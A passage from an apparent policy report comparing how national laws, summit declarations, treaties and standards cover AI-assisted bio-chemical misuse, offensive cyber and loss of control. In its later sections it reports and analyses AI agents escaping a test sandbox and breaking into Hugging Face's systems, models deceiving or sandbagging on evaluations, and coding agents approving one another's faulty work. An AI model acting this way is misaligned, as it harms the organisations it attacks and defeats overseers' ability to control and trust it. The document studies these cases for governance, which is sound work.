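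These duties depend on conditions that few models meet, including a compute threshold ten times the EU's. The act and its decree also create no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Unusually, it covers incidents that have not happened yet but might spread through the financial system. A draft notice under the Framework Act may extend reporting to operators of high-performance AI.

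Japan passed an act to promote AI in 2025. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. A developer could cooperate fully without checking whether its model would help make a nerve agent, so the act covers none of the three risks, at least until a policy under it calls for more. Schwab and colleagues record no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI.

That record may understate the pressure on companies. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". One interview is weak evidence, and the guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government. Still, the interview is a reason for coders to record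 legal force and actual compliance separately.

Singapore publishes testing methods that companies can choose whether to use. Its 2025 AI Verify framework contains the only pre-release CBRN provision outside the EU. Its other tools cover red-teaming, manipulated prompts and training data integrity, which mostly concern attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. Its 2024 generative AI framework recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold but doesn't set the threshold. The firmest commitment is the government's own promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models.

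| Text | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Framework Act and decree | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, open to dispute | Binding above the threshold |
| Japan: AI act of 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | No penalties |
| Japan: purchasing guideline of 2026 | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Applies to government suppliers |
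| Singapore: AI Verify (2025) | Direct | Coverage uncertain | Not named | Voluntary |

South Korean law requires companies to consider chemical weapons, even though it does not mention them. Singapore's text does mention them, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

### Whether such states can constrain frontier developers

Schwab and colleagues summarise essays from 2026 in which the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that these states should stop trying to control how companies develop frontier models and instead govern how people deploy them. He points to the EU, the strongest case, where the AI Act has been repeatedly delayed and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He doubts that international agreements can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that technology rules reaching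 beyond a state's borders worked when few people were paying attention, but that AI now gets too much attention for this to work.

Schwab and colleagues concede much of this in their reply. They find that most of these states have already done what Leicht recommends, since their rules mainly concern deployment, government purchasing, online platforms and supervised firms. They regard this as a distinct design rather than a failed attempt to copy the EU.

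Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK would need an act of Parliament, rather than a treaty or a new testing method, to give the UK's AISI the power to demand access or delay a release. States can also rely on each other's powers. For example, a state that recorded serious incidents could share its records with the AI Office, which can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market.

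How much a foreign rule protects people in these states depends largely on whether it changes the model itself or only the paperwork. Christoph, whom the researchers cite, argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law demands it. In that case, South Korean rules would do little for anyone outside South Korea. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that the safety measures in the EU Code apply to the model itself, and that maintaining a different version for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for bio-chemical misuse, because a developer that has removed weapons knowledge from a model to satisfy one regulator has little reason to put it back for other customers. Filters around the model, however, are easier to vary by country.

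Leicht's advice also suits some risks better than others. Deployment rules can require a hospital or a bank to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. They do little about a criminal abroad who uses a downloaded model, and they can't prevent a loss of control that begins in a developer's test environment in California. To prevent that, a state that hosts no developer has to rely on the law of the state that does, or on the developer's wish to keep selling in its market.

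The EU's first formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2026, are an early test of that second kind of pressure. They show that an outside regulator can question American developers, but the EU has not yet forced one to change a model. Few of the other nineteen jurisdictions have a market large enough to attempt that alone.

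## International declarations, treaties and technical standards

States that cannot constrain frontier developers alone have so far mostly agreed on descriptions of the danger rather than on shared rules. The G7 and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul produced texts that name some or all of the three extreme risks, but none is legally binding. The first binding treaty on AI is built around human rights rather than a list of dangers, and it was still not in force in September 2026.

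### Texts that list risks

The earliest of these texts is the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, dated 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The full text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), sets out eleven voluntary actions for developers. Under the first, they "commit to devote attention", "as appropriate", to a list of risks that includes CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

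The code therefore directly covers bio-chemical misuse and offensive cyber, but only part of loss of control. It doesn't list systems that stay on their own server and resist shutdown. Those would be covered indirectly, by a more general clause against systems that pose substantial risks to safety.

The G7 added that offensive cyber capabilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer could therefore follow the code and still release a model that finds software flaws, provided it had considered how the model could be misused. The words "as appropriate" also let the developer decide when a risk deserves attention.

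Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised substantial risks from "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration covers all three risks directly, but its wording is loose. It doesn't mention weapons or chemistry, and a strict coder might dispute the biological entry because misuse of biotechnology could mean several things.

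The declaration is broader than the EU and US state rules in that it covers narrow AI whose harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which could include a specialised program that designs toxic molecules. However, it only encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. This wording does not cover a government that uses AI in its own weapons programme, although the statement also affirms the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention.

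The Seoul wording is the clearest of the three on loss of control. It refers to models that evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. The ministers didn't name offensive cyber, but their general call to assess and prevent adverse impacts covers it indirectly. They also mentioned a model's robustness against "malicious adversarial attacks", but the model is the target of those attacks. China took part at Bletchley but is not among the countries in the Seoul statement.

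According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed for the first time in the Seoul statement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The later EU Code and US state laws still let each developer set its own thresholds.

These texts have nevertheless influenced the wording of EU law. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and human intent, and its passages on weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication closely follow the Hiroshima list. The recital's mention of risks identified by "international approaches" is presumably a reference to these texts.

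### Texts that rest on general safety or human rights

The day before the ministers issued their statement, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had made voluntary commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), refers throughout to "severe risks" and names none of the three.

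Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This commitment goes further than the US state laws, which don't ban the release of a model that exceeds its developer's own thresholds.

These commitments cover bio-chemical misuse indirectly, because a company that never considered nerve agents would probably fall short of them. The clause that thresholds should align with international agreements the company's home government has joined strengthens this reading, since nearly every government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. No comparable weapons treaty applies to loss of control, so the company's own judgement of what is "severe" matters more there.

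Companies have supplied the missing list themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve of the safety frameworks that developers published after the summit. In the Seoul Declaration, a separate text from the same summit, governments only "note" the commitments.

AGORA labels the commitments "proposed" and "not yet enacted", although the companies had already agreed to them. A study that included only enacted documents would exclude the commitments but keep version 1.0 of TC260's framework, which is no more binding.

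The Council of Europe (2024) convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, focuses instead on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to its *Explanatory Report* (2024). Under Article 1, states must adjust their measures to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts in these areas.

A nerve agent attack would violate the right to life under any interpretation, and disabling a hospital probably would too. A state that took no measures against AI-assisted attacks of this kind would be ignoring some of the most severe possible impacts, so the convention indirectly covers bio-chemical misuse and offensive cyber. Its coverage of loss of control is open to dispute, because a government that considered this risk very improbable could argue that the same sentence justifies doing little about it. The measures may also "apply irrespective of the type of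 technology used", so a state might cite its existing laws on weapons and hacking instead of writing rules for AI developers.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the EU was the only signatory to have deposited one by September 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

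The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments signal support for rights-based regulation. If it entered into force, a Conference of the Parties would begin work. The Conference could interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it, but could not impose penalties. It would be an obvious place to start if the parties wanted the convention to address loss of control explicitly.

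The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists recent United Nations texts on AI, including General Assembly resolutions on sustainable development and on building AI capacity, the Global Digital Compact, and a resolution that sets up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Their titles suggest an emphasis on development and institutions, but we can't tell from the titles alone whether any clause mentions pathogens or cyberattacks. These texts should therefore be recorded as "coverage uncertain", not as confirmed absences.

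The other group is older weapons law. Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Seoul ministers cite, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, however those actors learned to make them, so it covers bio-chemical misuse indirectly. But it binds states, which could comply through a general criminal ban without requiring anything of AI developers.

| Text | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control | Legal force |
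|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Direct | Direct | Direct for self-replication, otherwise indirect | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Direct, loosely worded; chemical not named | Direct, loosely worded | Direct, loosely worded | Political commitment |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, open to dispute | Voluntary |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Political commitment |
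| Council of Europe convention (2024) | At least indirect | At least indirect | Open to dispute | Binds states that ratify; not in force in September 2026 |
| UN texts on AI | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Coverage uncertain | Mostly non-binding |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Binds states |

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published by Forbes and reposted by GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. This aim is clearly relevant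 to weapons and cyberattacks, although it specifies only who should not have the models, not what they might do with them. It would do nothing about a model that escaped its own developer.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name specifies a risk, and coverage of all three risks remains uncertain. It will depend largely on whether the governments count near misses as incidents.

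GCSP's article argues that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. The Bletchley and Hiroshima texts give this some support. But the article describes all four as risks "nobody disputes" and then calls autonomous systems "the most debated". It also relies on texts of very different standing. The framework it credits to the United Arab Emirates comes from the company G42, and one of its Chinese examples, the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, has no official status.

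The article also favours an international compute threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The lower end matches California's threshold, which leaves out most of the models that the EU's rules already cover. Governments could therefore agree on a list of risks and still disagree about whether to regulate most of the models that pose them.

### How a management-system standard works

International standards bodies have instead agreed on procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, governs how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, including risk management. ISO 31000 describes risk management for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that guidance to AI.

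Suppose a company builds a general-purpose chatbot and follows these standards. It first defines the scope, including what the system is for, who will use it and whether the company is its producer, provider or customer. It then sets objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. Next it looks for risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, compares the results with the level it accepts, and reduces any risk that is too high. It records each step and repeats the process as circumstances change.

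None of these steps specifies which risks to consider. The company might identify biased answers, leaks of personal data and service failures, and treat all of them carefully. An auditor could confirm that it had followed the procedure and documented its decisions. Another company could follow the same steps and rank nerve agents as its top risk.

The annex of ISO/IEC 23894 lists sources of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, these include complex environments, hardware problems, lack of transparency and immature technology. Any of these might contribute to a disaster, but none is itself an extreme risk.

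The standards' coverage is therefore indirect by design. Risk identification means finding "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so a frontier developer that never considered weapons or cyberattacks would have done it badly. It could more easily defend leaving out loss of control, at least before the incidents of July 2026. ISO/IEC 23894 also recommends consulting incident reports on similar systems, so that omission would now be harder to justify.

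Like an open-ended legal duty, a procedural standard can cover dangers that its drafters didn't foresee. It also suits companies with different products. A firm that makes hearing aids with built-in AI has little reason to study pathogens, and requiring every organisation to do so would waste effort. Governments that disagree about which AI risks matter most can still recognise the same procedure.

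Established industries also have long experience with such methods, and they often state acceptable risk as a number that outsiders can challenge. In US aviation, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

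### Company frameworks compared with standards

Companies' own safety frameworks do the opposite and start from a list of risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. It largely leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers much more than risk.

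They found that standards prescribe ways to identify risks, while company frameworks tend to specify risks such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence in advance. The frameworks also contain practical measures that general risk standards rarely include. For example, some companies run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous capability and investigate further only if they find them. Some also provide for outside testing and staged release. Meta uses its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model or release it.

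The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, justifies using a list on the grounds that frontier frameworks exist to deal with risks that conventional risk management may not handle adequately. The argument is strongest for bio-chemical misuse. A company needs specialists and a dedicated test to find out how much its model helps a novice make a toxin, and a general risk workshop won't reveal this.

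The risks a framework lists depend on its criteria for including them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI considered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar but did not include measurability. Loss of control is hard to measure, so a company could leave out part of it for that reason alone. The "net new" criterion might exclude help with a chemical weapon if older tools already provide that help. A standard that requires a comprehensive search for risks would at least oblige the company to record such risks before excluding them.

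The frameworks are also weaker at explaining how serious a risk is. Their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely link these capabilities to the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, it is unclear whether the same tier represents equal danger for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Risk standards would require the company to justify its criteria and check whether its existing safeguards work. They also make top management accountable for managing risk and assign oversight to a separate body, a distinction that only some companies draw.

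The same researchers recommend combining the two approaches. A future standard could require developers to show how they cover known frontier risks and how they search for new ones. The EU's Code of Practice already has this structure.

### Standards written for narrow AI

Most existing AI risk standards would need substantial changes to play that role. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that their drafters mainly had narrow systems in mind. A tool that reads X-rays has an intended use, a known group of users and a limited set of ways to fail, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. A developer that defines the scope as "answering customers' questions" may never consider misuse.

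Traditional techniques for finding hazards have the same difficulty. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each part of a process and ask what would happen if there were "more", "less" or "no" flow, pressure or heat. That works for a chemical plant with a fixed design. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier models' complexity makes such methods harder to apply, and that many of the safeguards for these models lack a long record of use. A company can therefore follow the procedure and still have little basis for its estimates.

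Many frontier developers have also begun measuring "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. This can undermine established risk management. For example, if each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of making a toxin by one percentage point, each looks acceptable compared with the last, but together they have raised the chance by ten points. Comparing total risk with a fixed limit would reveal the increase.

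Revising the standards will take time, because standards bodies work by consensus. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC reviews its standards every three to twelve years. TC260, by contrast, has issued a new version of its framework every year.

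## The same risk under different definitions

Official texts on AI often name the same risks but define them differently. Some cells in the table below have two entries because a government names the risk in one text and covers it in another through a general duty or an older law.

| Framework | Bio-chemical misuse | Offensive cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Direct: Code, Appendix 1.4 (voluntary). Indirect: Article 55 (binding) | Direct for large-scale attacks: Code, Appendix 1.4 (voluntary). Indirect: Article 55 (binding) | Direct: Code, Appendix 1.4 (voluntary). Indirect, open to dispute: Article 55 (binding) |
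| China | Direct: risk lists in TC260 frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 (guidance). Indirect, open to dispute: content ban in the generative AI measures (binding) | Direct: TC260 risk lists (guidance). Indirect: incident reporting measures (binding on network operators) | Direct: TC260 risk lists (guidance). Arguably direct: 2026 guidelines on agents (legal force disputed) |
| US, federal | Direct: risk list in the NIST profile (voluntary) | Direct: model threshold in Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Indirect: advice on deactivation in the NIST profile (voluntary) |
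| US, states | Direct: definition of catastrophic risk (binding) | Direct for unsupervised attacks only: same definition (binding) | Direct: same definition (binding) |
| UK | Direct: 2023 discussion paper (no force). Indirect: weapons acts (binding, in practice on users) | Direct: 2023 discussion paper (no force). Indirect: Computer Misuse Act (binding, in practice on users) | Direct: 2023 discussion paper (no force). Absent from the older statutes |
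| G7 and summit texts | Direct: Hiroshima code, action 1; Bletchley and Seoul risk passages (voluntary or political) | Direct: Hiroshima code, action 1; Bletchley risk passage. Indirect: Seoul statement (all voluntary or political) | Direct: Bletchley and Seoul risk passages; Hiroshima code for self-replication only (voluntary or political) |
| Council of Europe convention | Indirect: Article 1 (treaty, not in force in September 2026) | Indirect: Article 1 (same) | Open to dispute: Article 1 (same) |
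| ISO risk standards | Indirect: risk identification step (voluntary) | Indirect: same step (voluntary) | Indirect, open to dispute: same step (voluntary) |

The three state laws share a row because they define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. Only California's law is in force in 2026.

Every government in the table has at least one text that names bio-chemical misuse and one that names offensive cyber. Only the US state laws name all three risks in text that clearly binds developers. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between the EU and American rules to the people who shaped them. The same few companies, academics and civil society groups contributed to several drafts between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The drafts have similar headings, but the tests under them still differ.

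### Bio-chemical misuse: knowledge, novices and experts

A definition of bio-chemical misuse can depend on what a model knows, whom it helps or how good its help is. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 emphasised weapons knowledge reaching the wrong people. The ministers at Seoul referred to meaningful help for non-state actors, trained or not.

Under the American state laws, the help must be "expert-level assistance" to count, whether the recipient is a trained chemist or a beginner. But if a model coached a beginner through a synthesis using only elementary advice, its developer might argue that the help was below expert level.

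Under the EU Code, a model can pose the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which mostly concerns novices, or by significantly increasing the harm they could do, which also covers experts. The Code also covers more stages of an attack, from design and acquisition to distribution and use, while the state laws mention only "creation or release". A model that helped someone trick a supplier into selling a restricted chemical would easily fit the Code's wording, but it would fall under California's law only if a court treated the purchase as part of creating the weapon.

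The range of weapons also varies. The Code and the state laws include radiological and nuclear weapons. The Seoul passage covers only chemical and biological ones, so it would not cover help with a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material.

A minimum number of casualties can exclude a serious attack. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, as Chin recounts. If a model helped someone repeat that attack on the same scale, the 22 victims would be well below the more than 50 that the state laws require. The attack would meet the definition only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The Code's definition has no minimum.

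### How much help is too much

Developers can't tell from words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" when to stop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes figures. Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote it partly in response to the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to define intolerable risks.

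Their preferred evidence on CBRN weapons is the uplift study, in which participants write attack plans with and without a model's help, and experts grade the plans for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

Raman and colleagues would call the risk intolerable if a model gave any of these results at any stage of an attack:

- the attacker's probability of success rises by at least 25 percentage points;
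- the plan's accuracy, completeness or another key quality rises by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100;
- where a study compares participants with experts, the model takes novices at least halfway to expert level, and the gain is at least 10 points.

The result can depend on which measure the developer reports. Suppose novices score 20 without the model and 40 with it, while experts score 60. The 20-point gain is below the 25-point limit, but it closes half the gap between novices and experts. The developer would pass if it reported only the change in score, but would fail if it compared its novices with experts.

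Small gains at several stages can also combine into a large one. Suppose an attack has four independent stages and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 70 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. The attacker is almost four times as likely to succeed, but neither the gain of 20 percentage points at each stage nor the overall gain of about 18 reaches the limit. Raman and colleagues warn that evaluators should consider how capabilities interact, but their numerical limits don't capture this effect.

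They also use different baselines for novices and experts. Web searches are a fair comparison for a novice. For an expert, they suggest comparing the model with technical documents that are not on the open internet, and testing whether it makes specialised biological design tools easier to use. A model that adds little to an expert's textbooks could still be dangerous when used by a beginner.

The state laws also set a baseline through their exclusion for public information. Another foundation model doesn't count as a public source, so a developer can't defend its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's gives the same answer. Raman and colleagues would include other language models in the baseline, but they also reject the idea that an existing, uncontrolled risk excuses a new one.

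They set their limits cautiously. They consider 25 points roughly equivalent to Anthropic's early-warning level at the time, and well short of the point where a novice performs like an expert. They also recommend treating dangerous knowledge as grounds for action even if a novice would probably fail to obtain the materials, because there are no reliable estimates of how often novices would fail. The figures are provisional, and the studies behind them graded written plans, which is weaker evidence than observing whether people can do the laboratory work. None of the official CBRN definitions in the comparison contains a similar figure.

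### Offensive cyber: assistance or autonomous attack

Chin classifies catastrophic risks partly by who acts. People carry out a CBRN attack, and an AI system causes a sudden loss of control, but either could carry out a cyberattack. Anyone who defines offensive cyber therefore has to decide whether to include attacks by people, by AI systems, or both.

Three attacks on a hospital network could differ in how much a person directs the AI. In the first, a criminal directs a model through every step. In the second, the criminal gives an agent the target and leaves it to carry out the attack alone. In the third, an agent with an unrelated task attacks the hospital without being told to.

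The cyber part of the state definition excludes the first attack and covers the third if the potential harm is large enough. It probably covers the second, because choosing a target in advance is arguably not "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" of what follows. The same attack could therefore be covered or excluded depending on how closely the criminal supervises it. The condition identifies autonomous attacks reasonably well but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

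Assistance is enough under the EU Code, so its definition can include the first two attacks if they are large-scale and sophisticated. The third is less certain, because "enabling" an attack suggests that the model is helping someone, and the examples refer to malicious actors. However, under the glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Code's safety chapter, a list that follows the word "including" is a minimum rather than a complete list, so the examples don't limit the definition to attacks with a human attacker.

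TC260's version 3.0 has entries for both attackers who use AI and AI agents that attack on their own. The Hiroshima code and Executive Order 14409 refer to cyber capabilities without specifying whether a person or an AI agent directs the attack. A developer can test for these capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws, without knowing who will direct the model.

Raman and colleagues also treat assistance as enough. One of their thresholds is whether a model has the expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. Another is whether it exposes targets that attackers previously left alone. The second is harder to apply before release because it depends on what attackers do with the model.

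The state laws also have an exclusion that matters for agents. AGORA's copy of SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Hacking agents often use ordinary scanning tools, so a developer might argue that the tools caused the damage. That argument would be weak if the agent had chosen both the tools and the target.

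### Loss of control: a tendency, an evasion or an outcome

Definitions of loss of control may refer to how a model tends to behave, what it does, or what people can no longer do. The EU Code takes the third approach, defining loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough.

The Code treats a model's tendencies separately, as possible sources of risk. Its list includes power-seeking and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. Signatories that find such a tendency must consider it in their assessment, even if they have never lost control of the model.

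The state laws require an act by the model, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that kept running because its shutdown mechanism failed would be outside human control, but it would be odd to say it had evaded anyone. The Code would cover that failure, but the state definition of catastrophic risk might not. Executive Order 14110 was narrower still, because the evasion had to involve deception or obfuscation.

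California and New York use a different phrase, "loss of control", in their incident reporting rules, and neither law defines it. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If the faulty model injured someone, its developer might have to report the injury even though it had no duty to assess that kind of failure in advance.

The frameworks also differ on deception during tests. Raman and colleagues give it a separate threshold because a model that hides its weapons knowledge from evaluators could be released without safeguards. The Code's glossary likewise covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Under the state laws, a developer might have to report a model that hid its knowledge in a chemistry test, because the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception.

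Loss of control can also happen gradually across a society. Chin describes a version in which no system escapes, but people hand over so much work to AI that they lose their economic independence and eventually their autonomy. The UK's 2023 paper describes a similar process. The state laws exclude this risk because they require the harm to come from a single incident. The Code's named risk also fits poorly because it concerns control of "a model", although a signatory might identify gradual loss of control in its wider search for risks to society.

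Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion of stock market value before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. If frontier models caused a similar crash today, the fall in share values, however large, would not count as damage under the New York State Senate's text.

### One event under several definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. This section compares that event with the wording of each text and is not a legal finding. It assumes that OpenAI did not intend to attack a real company, that nobody was hurt, and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

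| Text | Is it a cyber risk? | Is it a loss of control? | Does a threshold exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, if the attack was large-scale and sophisticated | Yes, if people could no longer reliably direct the agents | No casualty or damage minimum; scale matters for cyber |
| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | The conduct fits if nobody meaningfully supervised it | The conduct fits if the agents evaded OpenAI's control | Yes, on casualties and damage |
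| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, as evidence of capability | Not part of the threshold | No casualty minimum; the capability benchmark is classified |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | No casualty or damage minimum in the relevant entries |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Probably not an offence if nobody knew the access was unauthorised | Absent | No; the obstacle is the knowledge requirement |
| Hiroshima code | Yes, as an offensive cyber capability | Only under the general safety clause | No |
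| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Only under the general wording | Yes, if the agents got around safeguards | No number, but the risk must be severe |

The event is probably both a cyber risk and a control risk under the EU Code and under TC260's version 3.0, which came out two months later. It is mainly a cyber risk under the Hiroshima code and mainly a control risk under the Seoul statement. It may be neither under the Computer Misuse Act.

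The July event did not reach SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, so it was not a catastrophe under the law. But "catastrophic risk" in the law refers to harm that could foreseeably happen. If similar agents could break into a power company and cause $2 billion of damage, the event would be evidence of a risk that OpenAI's safety framework has to address.

OpenAI could also argue that a test is a form of human supervision, which would take the attack outside the cyber part of the definition. That argument would be less convincing if the testers didn't know about the break-in while it was happening. The part on evading control has no condition about supervision, so the event could still count as evidence of that risk.

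The EU classification assumes that the rules apply to models still being tested, which lawyers dispute. If the rules do apply, classing the event as both risks would affect what OpenAI has to examine. Measuring the agents' hacking skill would address cyber offence, but OpenAI would also have to find out why it could not keep the agents within the test.

The result could be different if an OpenAI employee had ordered the attack and supervised it throughout. The attack could still be a cyber risk under the EU Code, but there would be no loss of control. Under SB 53 it would meet neither part of the definition, even if the agents had entered the same systems and done the same damage.

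## What a mention in a text shows about protection

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, names loss of control as a risk. In it, OpenAI also says that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and restricts their outgoing connections by default. Two months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI may not have broken its commitment, because it lists the sandboxes under insider threats and the phrase "by default" allows exceptions. But the case shows that naming a risk in a text is little evidence of protection against it. The developer also has to test for the risk with a test that can detect it. Bad results have to lead to safeguards or a delayed release, and the safeguards have to work. Comparing texts shows whether they name the risk and sometimes whether they call for the later steps, but not whether anyone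 took those steps.

The Hugging Face intrusion also does not show that naming loss of control was useless, because nobody knows how often OpenAI's agents would have escaped if the company had never considered the risk.

### The case for naming risks and the case for general duties

When a framework names a risk, developers and regulators know what to look for and can share tests more easily. If five companies must all assess whether their models help people make toxins, someone has good reason to build one good test for all five, and the regulator can compare the results. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI makes a related argument that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards.

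Reports that use the same name for a risk may not be comparable. Two developers could both report on "CBRN risk" when one watched novices attempt a laboratory procedure and the other counted correct answers in a chemistry quiz.

General duties can cover unforeseen risks, so they become outdated more slowly than lists of specific risks. California's SB 1047 of 2024 did not name loss of control, but SB 53 named it a year later. A general duty to manage serious risks could have covered it in both years. A list might also narrow a company's attention, since staff who must report on the listed risks have less time to look for others.

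That last argument assumes that companies search more widely for risks when they aren't given a list. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which name no particular risks, offer a partial test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the policies that twelve companies published afterwards. Most of the companies monitor only two to four areas of risk, typically chosen from cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and hardly any describe a way to find others. General wording did not lead to a broad search in this case. A binding duty might work better, since companies facing fines would have more reason to look for other risks.

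### A fixed list with an open search

Legislators can combine the two approaches. The EU Code, for example, requires signatories to assess four named risks and search for others. Suppose a developer's testers notice that several coding agents have started approving one another's faulty work. None of the four named risks clearly covers this, so the developer would assess it as a possible new risk. If other developers reported the same behaviour, the regulator could add it to the fixed list so that other companies wouldn't have to discover it themselves.

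The EU Code's fixed list prevents developers who sign it from dropping a risk because it is inconvenient or hard to study. Cohere, for example, excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI from its framework, on the grounds that research into their likelihood is still immature. A signatory to the Code could not exclude them for that reason.

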